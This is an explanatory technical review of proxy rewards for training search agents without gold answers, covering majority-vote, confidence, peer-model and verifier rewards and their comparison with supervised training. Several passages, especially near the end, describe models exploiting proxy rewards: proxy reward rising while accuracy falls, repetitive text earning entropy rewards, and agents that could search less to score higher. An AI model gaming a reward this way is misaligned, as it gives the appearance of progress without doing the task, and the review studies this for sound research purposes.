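# Training search agents without gold answers: proxy rewards and how they compare with supervised training on question-answering benchmarks

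## How search agents are trained, and why correct answers run short

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by issuing search queries over several steps and reading the results. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the older way of connecting a language model to a document collection, usually runs a single search and has the model answer from the results. By contrast, a search agent decides for itself when to search, how to word the query and how to use the results, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025). This helps most when the second search depends on what the first one found.

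Reinforcement learning has become the standard way to train search agents. The model attempts the same question several times, a reward function scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour behind the higher scores more likely. The reward usually comes from a gold answer, which is the reference answer that a dataset supplies with the question and is assumed to be correct. Any training signal computed from gold answers counts as gold supervision. Gold answers are plentiful for encyclopedia trivia but scarce in many fields where people would want a search agent, so several research groups have turned to proxy rewards, which are computed without gold answers but should still rise and fall with the quality of the agent's work. How far a proxy can replace a gold answer depends on how the training algorithm uses the reward.

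### One question, from query to answer

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, built the agent that is now the standard gold-supervised baseline, and they print several of its attempts in full. In one, the agent has to name the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. It first searches for the fragrance, and the top passage, from Wikipedia, attributes it to Britney Spears. It then searches for her birthplace and finds a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. After a third search, for the location of McComb, it reads that the city is in Pike County and answers "McComb, Mississippi", which is the gold answer. A model that Jin and colleagues trained in a similar way but without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

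Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification. A more mundane explanation is also possible, since the agent's written reasoning just before that search includes the question of which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" is.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its queries, search results and final answer. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a sequence (a₁, o₁, …, a_T₋₁, o_T₋₁, a_T), where each a is an action by the agent, each o is the search result that follows, and the last action is the answer. The perfume trajectory has three queries and an answer, so T is 4. Its question is multi-hop, meaning that the answer requires combining facts from several documents. A rollout is a single attempt sampled during training, and the policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing the next action.

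During a rollout, the model writes each query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the software pauses the model, sends the query to the search engine, adds the top three passages to the text and lets the model continue. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts an instruction to rethink. The loop ends when the model writes an answer between another pair of markers or reaches the limit of four actions. The search engine in Search-R1 covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

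### From gold answer to reward

Search-R1 uses exact match (EM) as its reward, which is 1 if the answer string equals a gold answer after simple normalisation, such as ignoring capital letters, and 0 otherwise. Nothing else in the trajectory affects the reward. The perfume rollout gets a reward of 1, and so would a rollout that skipped the third search or guessed McComb without searching. Jin and colleagues did not add a reward for correct formatting because the model already followed the format. They also avoided a learned reward model, citing the extra computation and the sensitivity of large-scale reinforcement learning to the form of the reward.

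Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) of well-rewarded rollouts more probable and those of poorly rewarded rollouts less probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Much of the text in a rollout comes from the search engine. If training treated every token alike, a successful perfume rollout would push the model to reproduce a Wikipedia passage about white floral scents, and a failed one would push it away from the same passage, neither of which has anything to do with searching well. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text, computing the loss (the quantity that training minimises) only over tokens that the model wrote.

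The mask raised the average exact match over seven benchmarks from 0.343 to 0.431 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.262 to 0.303 for a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Scoring rollouts against each other

A training algorithm needs an estimate of the expected reward to turn rewards into model updates. Jin and colleagues' default, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to make that estimate. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops that network and compares each rollout's reward with those of the model's other rollouts for the same question. Jin and colleagues also trained versions of Search-R1 with GRPO, using five rollouts per question, and An and colleagues used GRPO with the same group size for their gold-free method.

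For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take five rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The mean is 0.4. The squared distances from it are 0.36 for the two correct rollouts and 0.16 for the three wrong ones, which average to 0.24, and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49. Each correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, about +1.22, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.4) / 0.49, about −0.82. The five advantages sum to zero. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by four instead of five, gets +1.10 and −0.73.)

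Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If the perfume rollout were one of the two correct ones, its unnecessary third query would get the same +1.22 as the second query, which found the birthplace. Training can separate good queries from useless ones only over many rollouts, and only to the extent that useless ones appear more often in failed rollouts.

If all five rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, when rewards are right-or-wrong and k of G rollouts are correct, the update is the average gradient of the correct rollouts minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. For five rollouts, that factor peaks at 0.49 when two or three are correct and is zero when none or all are. If an agent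 answers a question correctly with probability p, its rollouts are all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question that it gets right one time in ten, 59% of groups of five therefore provide no signal. Bay and Yearick report that 44% of groups provide no signal on a collection of 215,608 maths problems with eight rollouts each. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more questions to replace them.

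### What a proxy has to get right

Adding the same amount to all five rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so the model learns only from differences within a group. A proxy reward can therefore be useful even if it is badly wrong about how good a rollout is in absolute terms. Suppose a proxy scores the five rollouts above at 0.82, 0.70, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.69. No score on its own shows whether an answer is correct, but the advantages are +1.39, −0.81, −0.62, +1.03 and −0.99, with the same signs as the gold ones and similar sizes. Roughly, a proxy only needs to rank rollouts for the same question well.

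In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a reward's accuracy as the share of output pairs that it puts in the same order as the true reward. They prove that even a perfectly accurate reward can train a model arbitrarily slowly if it barely separates the outputs that the model is likely to produce. In their experiments, training on a proxy that spread the outputs further apart sometimes led to better performance than training on the true reward.

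GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which partly counters a narrow spread by scaling up small differences. This also scales up noise. Suppose all five rollouts are wrong and a proxy scores them 0.31, 0.30, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.30. A gold reward would score all five zero, so there would be no update. The proxy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.008, so the fourth rollout gets an advantage of +1.75, even though it is also wrong and scored only 0.01 above the next best. That advantage is larger than the one the correct rollouts received in the worked example.

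The division has drawn criticism even with gold rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it inflates advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. For example, a single correct rollout among five gets an advantage of +2.0. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing it made almost no difference on four competition-maths benchmarks (average accuracy was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without) and attributes this to the rewards being binary, sparse and free of noise. Many proxy rewards are graded and noisy, so this result is weak evidence that the division is harmless for them.

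Some instability also comes from GRPO itself. Jin and colleagues found that, even with gold answers, GRPO learned faster than PPO but its training reward eventually collapsed in long runs. A proxy-trained agent that deteriorates late in training may therefore have a bad proxy or may be showing the same GRPO instability. A sign of a bad proxy is that accuracy falls while the proxy reward stays high or keeps rising.

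### Seven benchmarks and two ways of grading

Comparisons between search agents mostly use the seven question-answering datasets on which Jin and colleagues tested Search-R1. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) describes all of them except Bamboogle. The dataset sizes below come from *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025), except those for TriviaQA and PopQA, which come from *Invar-RAG* (2024).

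| Benchmark | What it asks | Size of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Real questions from Google Search with answers in Wikipedia, mostly needing one fact | 307,000 training questions |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions written by trivia experts | 95,000 questions |
| PopQA | One fact about a named person, place or thing, made by filling a template from the Wikidata database | 14,000 questions |
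| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several Wikipedia passages | 113,000 questions |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Questions that link two or more Wikipedia pages, built from Wikidata and article text | 192,606 questions |
| MuSiQue | Chains of two to four single-fact questions, in which each step needs the answer to an earlier one | 25,000 answerable questions |
| Bamboogle | Two-step questions, written by hand, that connect unrelated facts | 125 questions |

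Researchers score agents on held-out portions of these datasets. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) lists 11,313 test questions for TriviaQA, 14,267 for PopQA, 7,405 for HotpotQA, 12,576 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 125 for Bamboogle. *Parallel Key-Value Cache Fusion for Position Invariant RAG* (2025) lists 3,610 for NQ. Bamboogle is so small that one question changes the score by 0.8 percentage points. Search-R1 trains only on NQ and HotpotQA, so its scores on the other five datasets show whether its skill transfers. An and colleagues kept this arrangement.

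Exact match is one of the two common ways to grade an answer. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it is strict about wording. One failure shown in the Search-R1 paper involves a question about the debut album by the band Weezer. The passage the agent found describes the album as self-titled and "often referred to as" The Blue Album. The agent answered "Weezer", but the gold answer is "The Blue Album", so it scored 0. Jin and colleagues classify the case as one of misleading search results and poor decomposition of the question, although the agent had plainly found the right album.

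The alternative is a judge model, a language model that grades an answer or a whole trajectory. An and colleagues give Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, the gold answer and the agent's answer, and have it grade the agent's answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They instruct it to ignore capitalisation, word order and misspellings of names, and to accept "San Francisco" when the gold answer is "San Francisco, California" and the question asked only for the city. A hedged answer counts as correct if it contains the gold answer and nothing that contradicts it. Judge models tend to give higher scores than exact match, so scores from the two methods are not directly comparable.

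If a judge grades answers by comparing them with a gold answer, training on its grades is still gold supervision. A judge provides a proxy reward only if it works without the gold answer.

### Why gold answers run short

Training questions are plentiful mainly for short searches. In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) put the combined NQ and HotpotQA training data of Search-R1 at 150,000 questions, well below the full sizes in the table because open-domain work uses a filtered version of NQ. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer questions from each dataset, it averaged 1.3 searches on NQ and 2.1 on HotpotQA. It averaged 2.7 on MuSiQue, which has only 20,000 training questions. For longer searches, Xu and colleagues point to human-written sets that are small and meant for evaluation. They call human annotation for long searches "prohibitively expensive" because the annotator also has to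 go through the whole exploration.

Supervised training on demonstrations needs a complete example trajectory for every question, including each query and reasoning step, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the gold final answer. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Search Self-play* that this eases the shortage but does not end it, because training at scale still requires many verified answers. Using a language model to write question-answer pairs does not solve the problem either, because a person or an automated system must still check each pair.

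Harder questions also have answers that are harder to check. In another of Search-R1's failures, the question asks for the director of an unnamed film whose cast included Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee on "Bonanza". The gold answer is Louis King. The sheriff was played by Ray Teal, who appeared in more than 250 films. To be sure of the answer, an annotator would have to compare the two actors' filmographies and rule out a second film with both men in it. Each further step in a question multiplies this work, and at some point the annotator is no more reliable than the agent.

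An and colleagues stress that gold answers are also very expensive or unavailable in specialised fields and in fields that change quickly. Specialised fields need expert annotators, who are few and costly. Where facts change, an answer that was right when it was written becomes wrong, and training then penalises agents that find the current fact. In the perfume trajectory, for example, the passage about McComb gives its population as 12,790, from the 2010 census. A gold answer taken from that passage would have been out of date after the next census.

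Some search tasks have no single right answer. An and colleagues also test their agents on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of open-ended research requests from ten domains that call for long, evidence-backed reports. Exact match can't score these reports because there is no reference answer to match. Graders score them against detailed criteria, which people must write for the purpose.

### Human input that remains without gold answers

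Methods presented as free of gold supervision do not compare the agent's answers with gold answers during training. They still rely on people in some of the following ways, which vary by method.

- Many need written questions. An and colleagues train on the questions of NQ and HotpotQA and leave the answers out. Such questions carry some help of their own, because the makers of the datasets selected or composed them to have short answers that Wikipedia contains. In the same comparison, a method that rewards agreement among rollouts (TTRL) trains on the questions of the evaluation sets themselves.
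- Some need answer entities, meaning a stock of names or facts that can serve as answers. Lu and colleagues, whose subtitle includes the words "without Supervision", start from a set of given answers and have the model write questions that lead to them.
- All need a document collection to search, and some also build their training questions from it. Xu and colleagues begin each question with a document drawn at random from Wikipedia, a source that volunteers have spent years correcting.
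- Several call on a stronger model. Gemini 2.5 Flash computes part of the reward for An and colleagues, and it writes and tests the questions for Xu and colleagues. Human labels went into the training of such a model, so some human supervision arrives second-hand.
- A judge that works without gold answers also needs written criteria. An and colleagues drew up theirs for one of their baselines from earlier research on how to evaluate search systems.

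Users differ in which of these inputs they lack. A hospital or law firm may have years of staff questions and a large document archive but no verified answers. It can use a method that needs only questions and documents, but a method that relies on a stronger model is an option only if such a model exists for its field and it is allowed to share its documents outside the organization.

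## Rewards from the model's own agreement and confidence

Agreement and confidence rewards require fewer resources than other proxy rewards because they need only questions and the model being trained. Agreement rewards score an answer by whether it matches the model's other answers to the same question, and confidence rewards score it by how sure the model was of the words it wrote. Researchers developed both mainly on mathematics problems, which the models solve without a search engine, and most of the evidence still comes from such problems.

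### Majority vote as the label

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known agreement reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions that later test it, without their answers. For each question the model produces N answers, ŷ₁ to ŷ_N. The most frequent one becomes the label y, and each answer gets the reward

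R(ŷᵢ, y) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise.

Training then proceeds as it would with a gold answer. Choosing the answer this way is usually called majority vote, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer.

For the earlier question about the birthplace of the singer behind "Curious", three of five rollouts might answer McComb, one Kentwood, Louisiana (where Britney Spears grew up), and one Houston. The vote would pick McComb, and GRPO would give each McComb rollout an advantage of +0.82 and each of the other two −1.22, the same as with the gold answer.

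Now suppose that three rollouts answer Kentwood, one McComb and one Houston. With the gold answer, the McComb rollout would get +2.0 and the others −0.5 each. With the vote, each Kentwood rollout gets +0.82 and the McComb rollout gets −1.22. Training on the vote makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely, so the next vote on this question is even more likely to be wrong.

A wrong label does not make every reward wrong. The Houston rollout still correctly gets 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit" and found it to be common on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. At the start of training, voting among Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers gave the right label for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that true labels would have given. The model's wrong answers were so varied that few matched the wrong label. The 92% somewhat overstates the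 quality of the rewards, though, because whenever the label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward of 1 is wrong too.

### What voting achieved in mathematics

Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, took the majority vote over all 64 and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of 500 competition problems. The results were striking in April 2025, though much stronger models have since made the scores unremarkable.

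The trained models also outperformed the majority votes they started from, which mattered more for later work. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. This is possible because each training step takes a new vote from the current model, so the labels improve as the model does. On MATH-500, training on votes performed nearly as well as training on the true answers to the same questions.

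*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on training questions that were separate from the test questions, which is closer to how people would train a search agent. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 7,500 problems. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% before training to 63.6%, both with votes as labels and with gold answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it reached 82.0% with votes and 82.6% with gold answers.

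Voting helped much less on questions that depend on knowledge. Zuo and colleagues also trained six models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9, compared with gains of 7 to 40 points on MATH-500. One likely reason is that voting can't supply a fact the model never learned. Another is that GPQA is multiple-choice. With only four options, wrong answers are more likely to match each other, so more of them are rewarded when the majority answer is wrong.

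The gain also depends on how hard the questions are. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They attribute the difference to a lack of prior knowledge. A search agent can look up some of the knowledge it lacks, but searching makes voting more complicated.

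### Votes among search agents

A mathematics answer is usually a number or a short expression, so a program can count identical answers. Search agents answer in free text. If five rollouts answer "McComb, Mississippi", "McComb, MS", "McComb", "Kentwood, Louisiana" and "Kentwood, Louisiana", three name the right town, but a vote over exact strings picks Kentwood because it gets two votes and each form of McComb gets one. Ignoring capital letters and punctuation does not change the result.

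The vote therefore has to group answers by meaning, for example with a judge model that decides whether two answers are equivalent. Zhao and colleagues mention a related method, EMPO, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Grouping that is too strict splits the right answer's votes, while grouping that is too loose may merge "1998" with "1999" or McComb with the county around it. A long research report may have no single answer to vote on.

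Agreement is also weaker evidence of a correct answer when the rollouts share their sources. Rollouts that send similar queries to the same search engine read the same text, so they tend to make the same mistake if a passage is wrong or out of date. For example, an agent asked for the population of McComb would find the 2010 census figure in most rollouts. If one rollout searched further and found a newer figure, its correct answer would lose the vote and receive a lower reward. Better searching could even increase agreement on the old figure, because more rollouts would find the passage that contains it.

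An and colleagues used both TTRL and a confidence reward as baselines for search agents. They object that neither specifically rewards finding the evidence a question requires. Exact match does not either, but it at least compares the output with a gold answer, which comes from outside the model.

Voting also takes a lot of compute with a search agent, since every vote requires a whole trajectory with several searches. Search-R1 uses five rollouts per question, far fewer than the 64 that Zuo and colleagues used for a vote.

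### Errors that more samples can and cannot fix

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can fail. In population-majority bias, the model's most probable answer is wrong, so the vote would fail even with unlimited rollouts. In finite-rollout variation, the answer that wins the vote in a particular sample differs by chance from the model's most probable answer.

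Their analysis assumes a question with two possible answers and an odd number m of independent rollouts. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled vote picks a different answer from the most probable one. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

So U equals V when the most probable answer is right, and 1 − V when it is wrong. If a single rollout is correct with probability ρ, then V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), a bound that shrinks quickly as m grows.

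Suppose a single rollout is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of five rollouts is then wrong about 32% of the time, and a vote of 65 only about 5% of the time. If a single rollout is right 40% of the time, the same increase raises the error from 68% to about 95%. Extra rollouts therefore make the vote more accurate on questions the model usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. The misleading web page puts a question in the second group because it changes the agent's most probable answer.

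Without outside information, a method that relies on votes cannot distinguish a decisive wrong majority from a decisive right one. Wang and colleagues therefore target only the chance errors. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. The model produces 32 rollouts per question, and the method pairs those that have the most frequent answer with those that do not. It then measures κ, the share of rollouts that gave the most frequent answer, and sets the temperature for that question to β = β_base × κ. A split vote therefore lowers the temperature, which puts most of the weight on pairs that the model already ranks in the intended order. The model has little left to learn from these pairs, so the update tends to be smaller.

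PC-Dr.DPO also stores the rollouts for a question when they first become unanimous. If a later vote on that question picks a different answer, the model trains on the stored rollouts instead. Removing this safeguard lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%.

Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 cases. In two of those 24, every method collapsed, so a fairer count is 22 of 28, including four ties. The gains were mostly modest. On MATH-500, PC-Dr.DPO beat TTRL by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

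Other methods discard questions with doubtful votes. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write its own mathematics problems and keeps those where the winning answer's vote share falls between a lower and an upper limit. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also requires the ratio of the winner's votes to the runner-up's to reach a set minimum. If the top two answers have five and four votes out of twelve, for example, the ratio is only 1.25, and a few different rollouts could reverse the result. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a winning answer as correct only under strict consensus, and also labels some answers as wrong. None of these filters catches an error when the model's rollouts strongly agree on it.

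*CoVerRL* (2026) does target such errors. The model checks its own answers, and a question stays in training only if most of the checks on the winning answers are positive. This helps to the extent that the model is better at spotting mistakes than at avoiding them.

### Confidence instead of agreement

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it writes the next one, so it is possible to compute a reward from a single answer without any vote. Zhao and colleagues call this approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF). Their version of it, Intuitor, uses a measure called self-certainty:

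self-certainty(o | q) = (1/|o|) Σᵢ KL(U ‖ p(· | q, o₍<i₎))

Here q is the question, o is the output, |o| is its length in tokens, and p is the model's distribution over the next token given everything before it. U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Self-certainty is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability at every step, and it rises as the distributions become more uneven. GRPO uses self-certainty in place of the correctness reward.

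Entropy minimisation is the closest alternative. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the method RENT rewards the negative of its average over the output:

r = −(1/|o|) Σᵢ H(p(· | q, o₍<i₎))

Both rewards favour confident text, but they can disagree about which text is more confident. Consider a single step with a vocabulary of four tokens (using natural logarithms):

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy reward |
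|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | −0.71 |

In the last row, the model splits nearly all its probability about evenly between two tokens, which could be the start of "McComb" and the start of "Kentwood". Self-certainty is still highest in this row because it averages over the whole vocabulary and the other two tokens have almost no probability. A high value thus means that the model gives most continuations very low probability. The model may still not favor a single continuation, and one it does favor may be wrong.

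Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty works nearly as well as gold answers in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B trained on self-certainty reached 61.2% on MATH-500 and 79.2% on GSM8K. Its improvement over the untrained model was 74% of the gold-trained model's improvement on MATH-500 and 78% on GSM8K, compared with 100% and 96% for voting. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the model trained on self-certainty improved from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the gold-trained model fell slightly to 8.5%.

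Some of these gains come from learning to respond in the expected format. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K because it mostly produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. After training on self-certainty it scored 71.1%, and that gain can't all be new mathematical ability. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored lower before training (55.3%) than the 3-billion-parameter model (67.3%). A search agent that already follows its format has less to gain in this way.

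Rewarding low entropy was less reliable in the same experiments. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy peaked at about the same level as with self-certainty, but then declined steadily. Zhao and colleagues point out that repetitive text has low entropy, so a model can earn the reward by repeating itself.

Confidence can also be used to weight votes. SCOPE, the method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adds up the confidence of matching answers instead of counting them. In the paper's example, a wrong answer has three votes out of eight and the right one has two, so the right answer wins if its average confidence is more than one and a half times that of the wrong one. To keep the labels diverse, SCOPE also divides the answers into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own label, chosen by a confidence-weighted vote over a fresh random sample of all the answers. It raised Qwen3-8B's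 average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks to 62.2%, compared with 58.2% for TTRL and 52.1% for Intuitor.

A search agent's confidence reward can cover everything the model writes or only the final answer. If it covers everything, it also rewards predictable queries, such as ones that repeat the question word for word. Scoring only the final answer avoids this, but an answer is easy to predict once it appears in a retrieved passage. The model may copy the wrong town, "Kentwood, Louisiana", from a page about the singer's childhood as confidently as it would copy the right one from a better page.

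### Labels from a peer model

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, look for a less circular signal by training two models at once. The models share no parameters. Each answers the same question twelve times, and the majority vote of one model becomes the label for the other:

reward for answer k of model A = 1 if it equals the majority vote of model B, and 0 otherwise.

Model B learns from model A's vote in the same way. The approach relies on the two models making different mistakes, so Yang and colleagues pair models from different families, such as Qwen and Llama. Before training, exactly one model in such a pair was correct on 29–31% of problems, compared with 19–25% for two copies of the same model. In the full version, Co-RL+, one of the two models also receives each question in a rephrased form.

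Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a question has one right answer and one combined wrong answer. A model that learns from its own votes ends up always right if its initial probability p of a correct answer is above one half, and always wrong if it is below. Two models that learn from each other, with initial probabilities p_A and p_B, both end up right if p_A + p_B is greater than 1. For example, if p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.2, model B improves because it gets mostly correct labels from A, while A gets worse because it gets mostly wrong labels from B. But A changes slowly because it is nearly certain of its answer. Under the equations, with three rollouts each, B improves almost four times as fast as A deteriorates, and both end up right.

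The same result implies that training with a weak model can make a stronger one worse. If p_A is 0.6 and p_B is 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and both models end up wrong, although model A would have reached the right answer on its own.

The models were trained on mathematics problems and tested on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. The table shows their average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
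|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 38.7 | 50.4 | 44.7 |
| Gold answers | 47.4 | 43.0 | 57.9 | 47.1 |
| Own votes (TTRL) | 47.3 | 43.1 | 54.9 | 46.1 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 45.6 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 44.8 |
| Entropy (RENT) | 44.9 | 38.6 | 56.7 | 44.7 |
| Peer votes (Co-RL+) | 49.3 | 43.9 | 58.3 | 47.7 |

Co-RL+ outperformed training on gold answers for all four models, but by less than one point on three of them. The two methods also differ in more than the reward, because Co-RL+ uses questions rephrased by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Co-RL+'s advantage over TTRL is better supported. It remained when Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same training and sampling budget, and it tended to be larger for pairs of models that disagreed more. By the end of training, the two models' votes agreed on 79.8% of problems when both came from the same family, and on 60.4% under Co-RL+.

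In the table, confidence rewards helped the Qwen models but did almost nothing for the Llama models, where voting still worked. Zhao and colleagues had found that a confidence reward raised Llama-3.2-3B from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH-500, but Yang and colleagues saw the same model fall from 43.8% to 40.8% with the same kind of reward. The outcome therefore seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

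Two search agents from different model families would still read the same misleading page if they used the same search engine. Giving them different search engines or document collections might do more to make their errors independent than using different model families. The Co-RL experiments could not test this because they did not use search.

### Likelihood under a separate model

A second model can also supply a confidence score instead of a label. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, measure how probable an answer is according to a separate model, the verifier, which does not change during training. Averaged over an answer of T tokens, the reward is

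r = (1/T) Σₜ log p_verifier(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. An answer that the verifier finds unsurprising gets a high reward. In the main experiments, Gorbett and Shirazi compare rollouts position by position, so different tokens in the same answer can get different advantages. No vote is necessary, which makes the method usable for open-ended requests.

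Models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters were trained to follow general instructions, and two stronger language models compared their answers from before and after training. The trained models won 52.5% to 71.4% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win, where 50% would mean no change. Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest win rate, 71.4%, compared with 58.0% for RENT.

The win rate depended on the verifier. In separate tests with the same small Qwen model, it was 70.0% with a larger Gemma model as verifier and 63.0% with the small model as its own verifier. Even a verifier with random weights produced 55.8%, so part of the improvement did not come from the verifier's knowledge. Gorbett and Shirazi's model won only 44.0% of its comparisons with a model trained with DPO, which uses preference labels, although they say their method matches DPO.

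An answer can be false even when the verifier assigns it a high probability. When asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, one of the trained models answered "No" and then gave the new name, Meta Platforms. Gorbett and Shirazi present this as one of the better outputs. They did not test factual question answering or search. In those tasks, a verifier given only the question may assign a low probability to a correct but recent fact. If it is also given the retrieved passages, it will assign a high probability to an answer copied from a wrong page.

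## When self-generated rewards track correctness and when they fail

Models trained on majority votes often improve nearly as much as models trained on gold answers, even though a vote only returns the model's most frequent answer and adds no information about the question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, collected published results in mathematics and computed the gain recovered, which is the proxy-trained model's improvement over the untrained model divided by the gold-trained model's improvement. When the training questions were separate from the test questions, votes recovered 55% to 100% of the gain in six settings. Intuitor, the self-certainty reward, recovered 76% to 111%, also in six settings.

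Training a model on its own majority answers can make those majority answers more accurate. On MATH-500, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer over 64 samples per problem (maj@64) from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only made the model more confident in its most frequent answers, this accuracy would not change, so something learned on one question must help on others. Explanations of voting differ in how much importance they give to this effect.

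### Sharpening

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give a pessimistic account that starts from single questions. They classify rewards based on votes or confidence as intrinsic, meaning computed only from the model's own outputs. They argue that all intrinsic rewards lead to sharpening, in which the model concentrates its probability on the answers it preferred at the start.

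The calculation for votes is short. Suppose that a share p of the rollouts gives the majority answer, and that training maximises the vote reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. The best policy for this objective gives the majority answer the share

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the formula raises the majority answer's share from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real training step raises it by less, but He et al. prove that the share still converges to 100% if the majority answer never changes and every step increases its share. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so sharpening helps on questions where the majority answer is correct, and on the others it removes the correct answers the model still produced.

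Experiments on single problems mostly fit this picture. He et al. took 25 problems from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 rounds, using a confidence reward. They found that the answer the model gives when it always picks its most probable next token switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of what it would have answered anyway.

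### Early gains, then collapse

On larger training sets, He and colleagues found that test accuracy rose and then fell when the rewards came from votes. They trained the same model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with votes and once with gold answers. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained on votes at first matched or beat the one trained on gold answers. Later its accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising, and fewer of the rewards matched those that gold answers would have given.

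They then tested five intrinsic rewards while varying the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, drift penalty and number of rollouts. Nearly every setting ended in decline. Combining the most stable choices only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Rewards based on votes and self-certainty failed gradually. Rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text, as Zhao and colleagues had also warned. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses very short, because each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below one. A search agent trained on that reward could raise its score by searching less, since every query adds tokens.

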